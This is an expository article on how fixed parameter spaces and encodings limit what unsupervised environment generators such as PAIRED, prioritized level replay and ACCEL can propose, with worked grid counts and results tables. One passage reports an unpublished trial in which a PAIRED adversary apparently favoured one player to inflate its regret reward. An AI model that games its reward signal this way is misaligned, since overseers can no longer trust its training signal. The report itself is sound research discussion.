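# How fixed parameter spaces limit the tasks that automatic environment generators can propose

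## Environments with free parameters, and what their designer fixes

Unsupervised environment design is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an algorithm, rather than a person, chooses the environments in which an agent trains. The agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) to collect more reward. Most training happens in simulators, and an agent that has practised in only a few simulated worlds tends to do badly in others. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, adds that learning stops once the agent has mastered the available worlds. Variety helps, but designing thousands of mazes or racetracks by hand is impractical, so researchers use a program, called the generator or teacher, to propose environments for the agent, called the student.

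A designer first writes a simulator and leaves some of its settings open, such as the positions of walls in a maze or the width of gaps in an obstacle course. The generator chooses values for those settings and can change nothing else. However long it runs, it will never propose an environment that differs in the parts the designer fixed. The best-known systems of this kind (POET, PAIRED, prioritized level replay, ACCEL and XLand) date from 2019 to 2023, and each drew its environments from a range that people had set beforehand.

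### The underspecified environment

The standard formal description comes from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They start from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the usual model of an agent that sees only part of its world. It is a tuple ⟨A, O, S, T, I, R, γ⟩:

- A is the set of actions, O the set of observations and S the set of states the world can be in.
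- T is the transition function: given a state and an action, it returns a probability distribution over next states.
- I determines what the agent observes in each state, and R the reward it gets there.
- γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

An *underspecified* POMDP adds a parameter space Θ, the set of settings the designer allows for the free parameters. The tuple becomes ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩, and a setting θ ∈ Θ enters through the transition function T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S), where Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. In a maze, for example, a step north from a given cell succeeds if the next cell is empty under θ and fails if it contains a wall. Fixing θ gives an ordinary POMDP, which researchers call a level.

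The definition lets θ change at every time step, so a full setting is a sequence of θ values. Dennis and colleagues vary θ this way in a simulated one-legged hopper, where the generator applies extra torques to the joints at each step. In their mazes, everything is in place before the student moves. Newer papers mostly use the simpler case of one fixed θ per level, as *PACE* (2026) and *COvolve* (2026) do. *COvolve* gives the number and position of obstacles and the size of the grid as typical parameters.

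Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, widen the definition so that θ may also determine the starting state and the reward function. They compare the underspecified environment to a level editor. The comparison is apt because a level editor's user can place only the elements it provides.

Designers have fixed most of what the formalism allows to vary. In both versions of the tuple, the actions and observations do not depend on θ. The transition function does, so θ could alter gravity or let the agent pass through walls, but in the mazes it only changes where the walls are, and walls always block the agent. The designer also sets the maximum length of an episode. The reward usually stays the same too. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* that earlier methods of environment design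 varied the level but not the agent's task, and they built ATLAS to vary both. Of the five older systems, only XLand changes the goals from one environment to the next.

Here, a task is a level together with the reward that defines success in it. If the reward never varies, choosing a level also determines the task. Jiang instead treats "level" and "task" as synonyms, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use "task" for the instruction alone.

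Keeping so much fixed has a purpose. Jiang notes that an agent can carry a skill from familiar levels to new ones when the levels share their observations and dynamics. He also gives the most general account of what Θ contains: every virtual environment comes from a program, so Θ consists of the variables that the program's generating routine can modify. The generator therefore cannot change a value that the programmer wrote in as a constant.

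### Parameter space, encoding and selection rule

It helps to keep apart three things that confine a generator, because they behave differently.

The parameter space, with its ranges, says which settings exist at all: at most fifty walls, say, or twelve control points for a racetrack.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) defines the encoding as a mapping from a parameter vector to an instance of an environment, and that mapping creates the space that a generator searches. The encoding can be direct, for example when the parameters are the coordinates of each object. It can also be indirect. *Watts* (2022), a software framework for such systems, also supports generators that store a neural network, which then places objects on an empty map one after another. In the car-racing environment that Mediratta and colleagues use, θ holds the coordinates of twelve points, and the encoding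 always draws a track through them, whatever values the generator picks.

The selection rule is the score or filter that decides which of the expressible levels the student will actually train on.

Dennis and colleagues write a generator as an environment policy Λ: Π → Δ(Θᵀ), a function that takes the student's current policy and returns a probability distribution over sequences of settings. This notation separates the selection rule, Λ, from the set of levels it selects from. The distribution can change whenever the student's policy is updated, but the set it ranges over stays fixed. For every possible Λ, the support (the levels with a non-zero probability) lies inside the set of levels that the encoding can express. If all expressible levels share a property, then every level that any generator proposes is guaranteed to have it throughout training, whatever the generator's objective.

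### A grid small enough to count

Suppose an environment is a 3×3 grid with one agent, one goal and at most two walls, each on its own cell. The agent moves up, down, left or right. There are 9 × 8 = 72 ways to place the agent and the goal. The remaining seven cells can hold no walls (1 way), one wall (7 ways) or two walls (21 ways), so there are 1 + 7 + 21 = 29 ways to place the walls and 72 × 29 = 2,088 possible levels.

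Every level contains exactly one goal. Less obviously, no level requires a route of more than six moves, so no generator can produce a seven-move problem from this space. A level has at most two walls, which leaves at least seven cells free. A shortest route never visits a cell twice, so with exactly seven free cells it can take at most six moves. With fewer walls, the maximum is four.

A level is solvable if at least one policy can succeed in it, and some levels are not. Two walls can seal off a corner by occupying both of its neighbours. The level is then unsolvable if the agent is in the corner and the goal is on one of the six other free cells, or the reverse, which gives 12 unsolvable levels per corner. Across the four corners, 4 × 12 = 48 levels are unsolvable, leaving 2,040 solvable ones.

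A designer could remove the 48 unsolvable levels by allowing only one wall, because a single wall never divides this grid. But this smaller parameter space would also exclude 1,464 solvable levels, including every level that needs more than four moves.

The simplest selection rule is domain randomization, which draws settings at random without regard to the student. Dennis and colleagues define it as a uniform draw from the parameter space. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe it, equivalently, as giving every level the same score. Uniform over settings need not mean uniform over levels, however. Suppose the encoding takes a cell for the agent, a different cell for the goal, and then two cells for walls, one after the other, and a wall that lands on an occupied cell has no effect. The 2,088 levels are the same as before. Their frequencies are not:

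| Walls in the level | Levels | Unsolvable levels | Share with all levels equally likely | Share with two random wall draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 0 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 504 | 0 | 24.1% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 1,512 | 48 | 72.4% | 51.9% |

Unsolvable levels make up 2.3% of the draws in one case and 1.6% in the other. Jiang complains of this in general terms, saying that the distribution behind domain randomization can be an arbitrary by-product of quirks in the generating program.

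Other selection rules look at the student, and the most influential of them use regret. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the gap between the best achievable return there and the return that π gets:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here U is the expected discounted return. Computing it exactly requires the best policy for each level, which is infeasible to find in any large environment, so practical systems use estimates.

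On the small grid, suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and the student either always or never reaches the goal on a given level. Regret is then 0 on the 48 unsolvable levels, because nobody can do better than the student, and also 0 on levels the student already solves. It is 1 only where the goal is reachable and the student fails to reach it. A generator that maximizes regret will pick from those levels, and there are fewer of them as the student improves. Once the student solves all 2,040 solvable levels, regret is 0 on every level in the space, and maximizing it no longer favors solvable levels over unsolvable ones. The six-move ceiling applies throughout training.

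### How much the encoding decides

A level that a large parameter space can express may never appear in training. *PACE* points out that training on every level is infeasible when the space is large or continuous, so the agent sees only a small subset. That subset depends heavily on the encoding, even when a rule is used to select levels.

Costales and Nikolaidis (2024) tested this in *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity*. Their agent starts at the centre of a grid and looks for a goal. They encoded the goal's vertical position as the sum of k numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, scaled back to the height of the grid. Raising k keeps goals in the top and bottom rows possible but makes random draws cluster near the middle. At k = 24, the sum can range from −24 to 24, but its standard deviation is only 4. Neither ACCEL nor a refined version of prioritized level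 replay recovered the missing variety at this setting. Both had 9.6 million additional environment steps for scoring levels, but their selection rules had too little variety to select from.

An appendix by Dennis and colleagues reports a similar but unplanned comparison of two encodings. Their mazes have 169 free cells. In the version they adopted, the generator picks a cell for the agent, then one for the goal, then up to fifty for walls. In the version they abandoned, it went through the cells in order and chose whether to put the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. Students trained with the abandoned version solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, against about 15 with the adopted one. The abandoned version also had no fifty-wall limit, so the two versions differed in parameter space as well as encoding. Dennis and colleagues hypothesize that an untrained generator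 using the cell-by-cell encoding mostly produced impossible mazes, from which neither student nor generator could learn. They advise designers to make sure that random settings can produce feasible environments.

That advice shows that designers chose encodings to make training work. The encodings also ruled out some environments as a side effect, which designers seldom spelled out in their papers. Dennis and colleagues fault domain randomization for needing careful parameterization, yet their own appendix suggests that the alternative needs it too. Costales and Nikolaidis make the general complaint that these methods "implicitly require a very constrained environment generator", one in which every way of making a level harder also teaches the agent something useful for its eventual task.

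A few authors discuss the boundary openly. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) remarks that most encodings describe some fixed part of a larger environment, such as the landscapes in POET or the mazes in PAIRED. Jiang concedes that agents in his own environments would stop learning once they had mastered a limited set of challenges. Wang and colleagues say much the same about the hand-picked parameters in the original POET, which they replaced. All three treat the boundary as a shortcoming to overcome. Anyone who would rather rely on the boundary usually has to work out what it excludes from the encoding, as was done by counting free cells to find the six-move ceiling.

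## PAIRED: an adversary that places blocks in a maze

Dennis and colleagues introduced the underspecified environment along with PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), an algorithm that searches one. Its generator, the adversary, is a reinforcement-learning agent that builds levels for two other agents to play. The protagonist is the student, and the antagonist is a second learner with the same network architecture. The regret formula uses the antagonist's return in place of the best achievable return.

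### Three agents and one estimate

A round of training runs as follows:

1. The adversary picks a parameter setting, which produces a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play that level several times, separately.
3. The program takes the antagonist's best return and subtracts the protagonist's average return. The difference is the regret estimate.
4. All three agents update their policies. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise the estimate, the protagonist to lower it.

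In minimax training, a simpler scheme, the adversary's reward is the negative of the student's return, so its best strategy is to wall off the goal. PAIRED's antagonist removes this incentive. When the goal is walled off, neither the antagonist nor the protagonist gets any return, so the adversary gets no reward. The adversary is rewarded only when the antagonist does better than the protagonist on the same level.

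Because of the maze reward, the adversary also scores higher with easy levels than with hard ones. An agent that reaches the goal at step M of a possible T receives 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and an agent that never reaches it receives 0. Suppose T is 250 and the protagonist fails everywhere. A maze that the antagonist solves in 10 steps gives a regret estimate of 0.964, and one that takes it 100 steps gives 0.64, so the adversary does better with the shorter maze. Once the protagonist can solve the shorter maze too, the estimate for that maze falls to almost zero and the adversary has to find a harder one. In *PAIRED*, a blog post about the algorithm, Jaques and Dennis (2021) present this as the source of its curriculum.

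The experiments did not always follow the written algorithm, which trains both players on regret. In the runs that measured how complex the mazes became, the players learned from the ordinary maze reward instead, because this worked better. Dennis and colleagues suspect that regret was too noisy, since it made each player's score depend on the other's luck. In the runs that tested transfer to new mazes, both players optimized regret, as the adversary did in all the runs.

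The estimate can be too low or too high. If the antagonist also fails on a solvable maze, the estimate is 0, although the true regret may be close to 1. And because the formula compares a best result with an average one, two identical players that each reach the goal half the time will usually produce a positive estimate. Dennis and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the antagonist by giving the role to whichever agent was currently doing best. Both produced less complex mazes and weaker transfer, possibly because the adversary no longer had a fixed partner, which their equilibrium proof assumes.

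### Fifty-two turns on a grid of 169 tiles

The maze is a 15×15 grid with a border of walls, which leaves 169 free tiles. The adversary has one action per tile and takes 52 turns. It uses the first turn for the agent, the second for the goal, and the other 50 for walls. The turn number determines the type of object, so the adversary chooses only where to place it.

A wall placed on an occupied tile has no effect, so the adversary can build mazes with fewer than fifty walls. If the adversary places the goal on the agent's tile, the program moves the goal to a random tile. Every maze therefore has one agent and one goal on different tiles, whatever the adversary chooses.

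Count two mazes as different if the agent, the goal or any wall is in a different place, and ignore the direction in which the agent first faces. The number of expressible mazes is then

169 × 168 × Σ C(167, k), summed over k from 0 to 50, ≈ 6 × 10⁴⁷

where C(167, k) is the number of ways to choose k wall tiles from the 167 that remain. Counting the four starting directions separately brings the total to about 2 × 10⁴⁸. No training run could visit more than a vanishing fraction of them.

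Yet all of these mazes pose the same kind of problem: a walled grid, one goal, and the same reward for reaching it. The adversary can never propose any of the following:

- **A maze with more than fifty walls.** This excludes the usual puzzle-book maze. On this grid, such a maze has 7 × 7 rooms separated by one-tile walls, with a single route between any two rooms. It always needs 72 walls.
- **A maze with two goals, no goal or a goal that moves.**
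- **Any other object**, such as a door, a key, a hazard or an opponent.
- **A larger grid**, or a gap in the outer wall.
- **A different aim**, such as visiting two places in order or staying away from the green square that marks the goal.
- **A student with other abilities.** The agent always sees a 5×5 patch of the grid, and the adversary cannot widen its view or give it new actions.

The wall limit and the single goal come from the script of 52 turns. The remaining limits come from the simulator, so rewriting the script would not lift them. The list omits impossible mazes because the adversary can propose them at any time. Two walls can still seal off a corner, as on the 3×3 grid, and only the reward discourages the adversary from proposing such mazes.

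PAIRED does not depend on a particular set of objects. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes PAIRED running on MiniHack, a toolkit for building levels in the style of the dungeon game NetHack. There the adversary has ten placements on a 5×5 grid, and each can be a wall, lava, a monster or a locked door. This adversary can make a level dangerous, which the maze adversary cannot, because the designers gave it more types of objects to place.

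### The encoding that expressed more and trained worse

Dennis and colleagues abandoned an encoding that filled the maze cell by cell, from top left to bottom right, with one turn for each of the 169 tiles and four possible actions per turn. Counted in the same way as the adopted version, and excluding grids that lack an agent or a goal, this encoding can express 169 × 168 × 2¹⁶⁷ ≈ 5 × 10⁵⁴ mazes, including the 72-wall mazes. That is almost nine million times as many as the adopted version can express. Yet students trained with it managed paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the adopted version.

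Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary built too many impossible mazes this way. That may not be the full explanation, because the two versions' mazes start out about equally dense. If an untrained adversary picks all its actions equally often, it lays about 42 walls in the cell-by-cell version, a quarter of the 169 cells. In the adopted version it lays about 43, because some of its fifty placements land on occupied tiles.

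The two versions differ in where the agent and the goal end up. In the cell-by-cell version, choosing the agent or the goal again moves it to the current tile, so each finishes wherever the adversary last chose it. If the four actions are equally likely, both finish in the bottom row, where the scan ends, about 95% of the time, and they are four tiles apart on average in scanning order. In the adopted version, they start on two random tiles, which are 8.7 moves apart on average if walls are ignored. The cell-by-cell version may therefore have started training with very short paths and never moved away from them. However, a freshly initialized network may not choose its actions evenly, so this calculation does not refute the paper's explanation.

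On either account, the fifty-wall limit was adopted because it helped training. Dennis and colleagues chose between the two encodings as part of their hyperparameter search. For the complexity experiments, they kept the settings that gave the longest solved paths in the last fifth of training. The adopted encoding also lets the adversary finish a maze in 52 turns instead of 169, so its reward comes sooner. The exclusion of dense mazes was a side effect. Mediratta and colleagues later changed the limit, giving the adversary 25 wall placements in one set of experiments and a random number between 0 and 60 in another.

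### Pushing a robot's joints

Dennis and colleagues also tried PAIRED on the simulated hopper, a one-legged robot, where they had to decide how much torque the adversary could add to the joints. A minimax adversary with unlimited torque would make training infeasible, so they capped the added torque at a fraction of the agent's own strength. The agents first trained for 100 iterations with no adversary. The researchers then raised that fraction from 0.1 to 1.0 over the next 300 iterations, after which training continued with the adversary at full strength.

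At that point the minimax adversary was strong enough to make the task impossible, and it drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary could apply the same torques but kept the task solvable, because it earns no reward when the antagonist also falls over. The PAIRED agents also performed better in later tests with altered mass and friction.

The hopper example shows two ways to keep a task feasible. A low cap on torque restricts the parameter space, which protects the student even from an adversary rewarded for making it fail. Regret changes the rule for selecting settings and needs no carefully tuned cap. But the adversary can still choose impossible settings, so regret protects the student only while the adversary responds to its incentive as intended.

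Training failed for a different reason in an unpublished trial of PAIRED by Dennis and colleagues. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behavior by learning systems, describes the trial, a robot-control task in which the adversary changed the resistance of a joint during the episode. The adversary appeared to distinguish between the two players, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers never fully established how it did this. The two players may have drifted into different postures and positions, so that the current state revealed which of them was playing.

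This breaks the regret estimate, because a difference in returns measures regret only if both players face the same level. In the published hopper experiment, the adversary observed only the time step and both players received the same torques, so it could not favor either one. In the maze, the layout is complete before either player moves, and both play it. Both published experiments therefore guaranteed equal treatment by design, whereas in the failed trial it depended on the adversary, which had an incentive to treat the players differently.

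### Transfer results from 2020, and how PAIRED has fared since

To test transfer, Dennis and colleagues put trained agents into mazes that people had designed, with ten trials for each of five training runs. On the two hardest, the results were:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

In 2020 these figures were good evidence that the choice of levels matters. Domain randomization drew from the same kind of mazes as PAIRED, but seldom produced walls that line up. Jaques and Dennis illustrate this with a much simpler test level, Four Rooms. Random placement could have generated it but almost never would, so the agent never learned to walk around walls. However, the researchers chose the training settings using validation levels that included another maze and another labyrinth, so they knew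 what kind of test the agents would face, although the agents never trained on such levels.

Three years later, Mediratta and colleagues found two recurring failures. They call the first entropy collapse: in the mazes, entropy, which measures how varied the adversary's choices are, shrank during training until the adversary kept building a narrow range of sparse layouts. The second appeared in car racing, where the protagonist fell behind early and never recovered. The adversary settled on simple round tracks that the antagonist drove well but the protagonist still could not drive after five million steps. The adversary therefore kept collecting its reward, and the selection rule gave it no reason to build harder tracks, although the twelve control points could have described far more demanding ones.

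Their remedies changed how the agents were trained but not the parameter space. They gave the agents a bonus for varied choices, and in some versions they also trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, or each to imitate the other. The table gives average results on twelve test mazes and twenty tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The last column shows results for the strongest rival method that chooses or edits randomly generated levels.

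| Training environment | Original PAIRED | Best modified PAIRED | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, 25 wall placements | 24% solved | 59% | 64% (a refined prioritized level replay) |
| Mazes, 0 to 60 wall placements | 21% solved | 52% | 61% (ACCEL) |
| Car racing, mean return | 26 | 641 | 531 (a refined prioritized level replay) |

Some of the original algorithm's poor results may come from its settings. The baseline that Mediratta and colleagues inherited from earlier work had no bonus for varied choices, whereas the adversary in the 2020 transfer runs had one. Training length also differed in the second row, where ACCEL trained for 400 million environment steps and the PAIRED variants for 250 million. Still, the improvements are large, and they came from changing how the agents learned while the set of available mazes and tracks stayed the same.

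Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that PAIRED did only about as well as domain randomization on standard mazes. Their domain-randomized agents solved StandardMaze 99% of the time and Labyrinth 51% of the time, whereas the 2020 domain-randomized agents never solved Labyrinth. This was not a replication, because the implementation, the training settings and some of the test levels differed from the original ones. But it does mean that random placement can work better on this grid than the zeros in the 2020 table suggest.

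The same researchers then added a key and a locked door to the maze. The parameter space now included levels in which the student must fetch the key to reach the goal, though these made up a very small share of random layouts. PAIRED did extremely poorly on test levels that required the key, while domain randomization solved 52% of them on average. Mead and colleagues attribute PAIRED's failure to its regret estimate. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so if neither has learned to use a key, both fail and the estimate is zero. The adversary then has no reason to build more of these levels, even though the parameter space allows them.

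Training the antagonist also adds training time. In the same study, a PAIRED run on standard mazes took about 23.5 hours on one graphics processor, compared with just over 11 for domain randomization and just under 7 for prioritized level replay. *PACE* describes prioritized level replay as a response to the inefficiency of training an antagonist. The method uses neither an antagonist nor a learned adversary, and instead scores randomly generated levels from the student's own performance.

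## Prioritized level replay and ACCEL: choosing and editing levels

Prioritized level replay takes levels from an existing generator and decides only which ones the student should replay. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, designed it for simulators that build each level from an identifying number. They assumed that the simulator could rebuild a level from its number, but did not assume that anyone could see or change how it did so.

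### Replaying levels by score

Training runs as follows:

1. Before each episode, the program decides at random whether to introduce a new level or replay an old one. With a finite set of training levels, the chance of a replay equals the share of the set that the student has already seen.
2. For a new level, the program draws uniformly from the unseen ones.
3. The student plays the level and learns from it, and the program gives the level a score.
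4. For a replay, the program ranks the seen levels by score and draws one. High-ranking levels have a better chance, as do levels that the student has not played for a long time.

Throughout an episode, the student estimates the reward it has yet to collect, and the score is the average size of the error in that estimate. Levels at the edge of the student's ability score high, while those it always solves or always fails score low because they are easy to predict.

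The probability of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · rank(i)^(−1/β) / Σ rank(j)^(−1/β) + ρ · age(i) / Σ age(j)

where rank 1 is the highest score, age is the number of episodes since the student last played the level, and the sums run over all seen levels. For Procgen, a suite of sixteen video games with generated levels, Jiang and colleagues set both ρ and β to 0.1. The exponent is then −10, so the second-ranked level has 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. About 90% of replays go to a single level until its score drops, and most of the rest go to levels with outdated scores. This is a drastic change in how often levels appear. But every seen level keeps some chance of returning, and no level outside the training set ever gains one.

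Changing the frequencies was enough to improve results. Students trained on 200 levels of each game and then played unseen levels. With replay, their average return was 28% higher than with uniform sampling of the same 200 levels. The gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games, but its size varied widely. In BigFish the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, while in Maze it stayed at 5.5. In a separate test on grid mazes with obstructions, replay with 6,000 levels gave better results than uniform sampling from all of the roughly 4 billion levels.

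### What a seed tells the designer

In Procgen the free parameter θ is a random seed, an integer that starts the program's random-number generator. A designer can't infer anything about a level from the seed's value alone. Seeds 17 and 18 may give entirely different levels, and no range of seeds corresponds to "few enemies" or "solvable". To find out what a seed produces, someone has to read the generator's code or build the level and look at it. With PAIRED's maze encoding, by contrast, a designer can count the walls in a parameter setting before building the maze, and can forbid settings with more than thirty.

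Some inspection is still possible. A designer with 200 training levels can look at each one and delete the bad ones, which determines what the student will train on even if nobody understands the generator. This is impractical when the supply of seeds is unlimited, but a log of seeds is still a complete record of training, because the same seed rebuilds the same level as long as the code is unchanged. Jiang also mentions that identifiers let researchers hold levels back for testing.

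Jiang and colleagues present it as a strength that their method does not depend on how the generator works, since almost any seeded simulator will do. But the method cannot make a variation on a useful level, because a small change to the seed does not produce a small change in the level.

### Training only on replayed levels

In the original method, the student also learns from each new random level. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) removed this step in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. In their robust version, the student plays a new level only so that the program can score it, and learns only when it replays levels from a buffer of the highest-scoring ones found so far.

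Excluding random levels from training leaves less data, but it has a theoretical justification. Random levels can pull the student toward policies that suit unstructured layouts and fail elsewhere. Suppose a fraction q of training uses random levels, the rest uses levels of maximum regret, and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. Suppose also that training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither the student nor the selection rule could gain by changing alone. Then the student's worst-case regret is at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻)q above the lowest that any policy could achieve. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half the training is random, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. If q = 0, the student achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret.

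The proof does not show that training will reach an equilibrium, and it relies on true regret, which the program has to estimate. Jiang and colleagues tried two estimates. Positive value loss averages only the prediction errors where the student did better than it predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the student's predicted return from the highest return it has achieved so far on the level.

The result also describes the student's policy, not the levels. The generator still draws unsolvable levels as often as before. Their true regret is zero, so the selection rule tends to keep them out of the buffer. However, positive value loss can exceed zero on an unsolvable maze, for example when the student's predicted return rises as it enters a corridor of a kind that usually leads to a goal.

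Jiang and colleagues write that prioritized level replay "does not create new levels", but also that it can "generate novel and complex levels". Both statements can be true if "novel" means unfamiliar to the student. Replay can let the student train regularly on a very rare layout, but only after the generator has produced it. The method is still used. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) applied the original sampling formula to training inside a world model, a neural network that imitates a simulator.

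### ACCEL: editing the levels that score well

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, combined robust replay with an editor. They called the result ACCEL, for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. It works like this:

1. A starting generator draws simple levels, and the program stores those with high estimated regret.
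2. The student trains on a stored level.
3. The program copies that level and makes a few small changes. The student plays the edited copy without learning from it.
4. If the copy scores high enough, it joins the buffer, where the program can later choose it for training and further editing.

The program also keeps drawing some fresh levels from the starting generator. The researchers tested ACCEL in three environments:

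| Environment | Starting levels | A single edit | Edits per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 15×15 grid | Empty rooms | Add or remove a wall, or move the goal | 5 |
| Lava, 7×7 grid | Empty rooms | Add or remove a lava tile, which ends the episode if touched | 5 |
| Two-legged walker on rough ground | Low obstacles | Raise or lower one of eight terrain settings | 3 |

If an edit puts a wall or lava on the agent or the goal, the program moves the displaced object to a random tile, so every edited maze still has one agent and one goal. The published edit rules don't limit the number of walls, so ACCEL can in principle build every maze that PAIRED's abandoned cell-by-cell encoding could express, including puzzle-book mazes with 72 walls.

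The walker's settings have explicit limits, in the simulator's own units:

| Terrain setting | Starting value | Size of an edit | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height, lowest and highest | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Stair height, lowest and highest | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Steps in a staircase | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Ground roughness | Random, 0 to 0.6 | Random, 0 to 0.6 | 10 |
| Pit width, lowest and highest | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |

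Stump height, stair height and pit width each have two settings, a lowest and a highest value. Ground roughness and the number of stair steps bring the total to eight. A seed then determines the obstacles within those ranges. A designer can tell from the settings how high the stumps might be, but has to build the level to see where they are.

ACCEL did well in both larger environments. On twelve test mazes, its students solved 90% of trials when editing began from empty rooms and 88% when it began from random layouts with up to 60 walls. Robust replay reached 71% and domain randomization 62%. The starting levels mattered much more for the walker. ACCEL's average test return was 203 when editing began from easy terrain and 141 when it began from terrain drawn across the full range, compared with 103 for robust replay and 61 for domain randomization. Editing helped in each case, but Parker-Holder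 and colleagues conclude that starting simple is more important for the walker.

### Three nested sets of levels

The 3×3 grid with at most two walls illustrates the limits of editing. In this example, the starting generator draws only empty rooms, and each edit adds a wall, removes one or moves the goal. The generator can draw 72 levels. One edit makes the 504 levels with a single wall reachable, for a total of 576. A second edit makes the two-wall levels reachable, for a total of 2,088, which is every level the encoding can express. Five-move and six-move problems need two walls, so they cannot appear before the second edit, and seven-move problems never appear.

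In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) used a version of ACCEL to train four-legged robots on terrain with eight settings. One setting, the width of the gaps in the ground, ranges from 0 to 6 cm before the program scales it to the robot's size. The starting generator moves each setting at most a tenth of the way from its flat-ground value to its limit. Each edit changes two settings of an existing terrain, each by up to a tenth of its range.

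| Set of levels | 3×3 grid | Gaps in the terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting generator can draw | 72 levels, at most 4 moves | Up to 0.6 cm |
| One round of editing can reach | 576 levels, at most 4 moves | Up to 1.2 cm |
| Encoding can express | 2,088 levels, at most 6 moves | Up to 6 cm |

Reaching a gap of 6 cm takes at least nine rounds of editing. If an edit would widen the gap further, the program resets the value to 6 cm, so a 7 cm gap is impossible however long training lasts. Across all eight settings, the starting set fills only a hundred-millionth of the parameter space, and editing can reach the rest.

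Whether it does so depends on the selection rule. Random changes to the robots' terrain are as likely to make it easier as harder, and levels become harder only because the harder copies score better. The program also has to keep the intermediate levels. On the small grid, a student that already solves every one-wall level has zero regret on all of them. If the program then discards them, it can no longer reach the two-wall levels by single edits, although the encoding still allows them. Making five edits at once, as ACCEL does in the mazes, reduces this risk.

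Parker-Holder and colleagues explicitly assume that levels a few edits apart should have similar regret, but adding one wall can violate this assumption. Suppose a student fails to reach a goal in a corner with only one free neighbouring cell. An edit that fills that cell with a wall reduces the regret from its maximum to zero.

### The same levels in different proportions

A selection rule can also cause harm without adding or removing any levels, by changing the frequency of something the student cannot observe. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. If the student can work out the relevant parameters from what it has seen, the shift does not change which policy is best. Otherwise the student has to rely on how often each possibility occurred in training, which the rule has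 changed.

In the first experiment, the student crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the student cannot tell which. A correct apple gives a reward of 3, a correct banana gives 10, and the apple is correct in 70% of levels. Always choosing the apple therefore earns an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, compared with 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 for the banana. The banana remains the better choice as long as the apple is correct in less than 10/13 of levels, or about 77%. If a selection rule raises the share of apple levels from 70% to 78%, always choosing the apple becomes optimal in training, even though it is the wrong policy for the original levels.

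Robust replay did worst in this experiment because its regret-seeking rule kept switching which fruit was usually correct. Domain randomization kept the 70% rate but levelled off at a return of about 1.0, since its students struggled to get through the rooms. The best results came from letting replay choose the rooms while the program drew the correct fruit at its true rate.

The second experiment added invisible black ice to the car-racing environment. On average about 6% of the track was icy, though the rate varied from track to track. One might expect a regret-based rule to overdo the ice and produce timid drivers. In fact, robust replay showed its students less ice than domain randomization did, apparently because returns, and so regret, were higher on clear tracks. Its students had the lowest scores of the four methods, both at realistic ice rates and on much icier tracks:

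| Method | Return at realistic ice rates | Return with 40% ice |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 581 | 95 |
| Robust replay | 543 | 43 |
| Replay with ice drawn at its true rate | 618 | 75 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

Jiang and colleagues propose SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) as the remedy. The selection rule may favor icy tracks, but the student learns from simulated steps in which unseen ice is as likely as in reality, given what the student has experienced so far. This requires a simulator that can return to any exact state, and someone has to supply the true frequencies.

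Making ice rare in the generator therefore does not ensure that it will be rare in training. SAMPLR can correct the proportions, but its analysis assumes that every situation the student will meet after training can also occur during training. Reweighting cannot add ice if the encoding doesn't include it.

### When useful levels become rare

Replay depends on the generator sampling levels worth replaying. Mead and colleagues also tested replay in their key-and-door mazes, where few random layouts require the key.

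On the original 13×13 mazes, the main obstacle was the score used to choose levels. Replay solved 3% of test trials with positive value loss and 29% with maximum Monte Carlo, compared with 52% for domain randomization. With a new score, Maximised Negative Advantage, replay solved 84% using the same random generator, so the generator could already produce useful levels. The new score is high for levels where the student reached a promising position and then did worse than it could have, and zero for any level the student has never solved.

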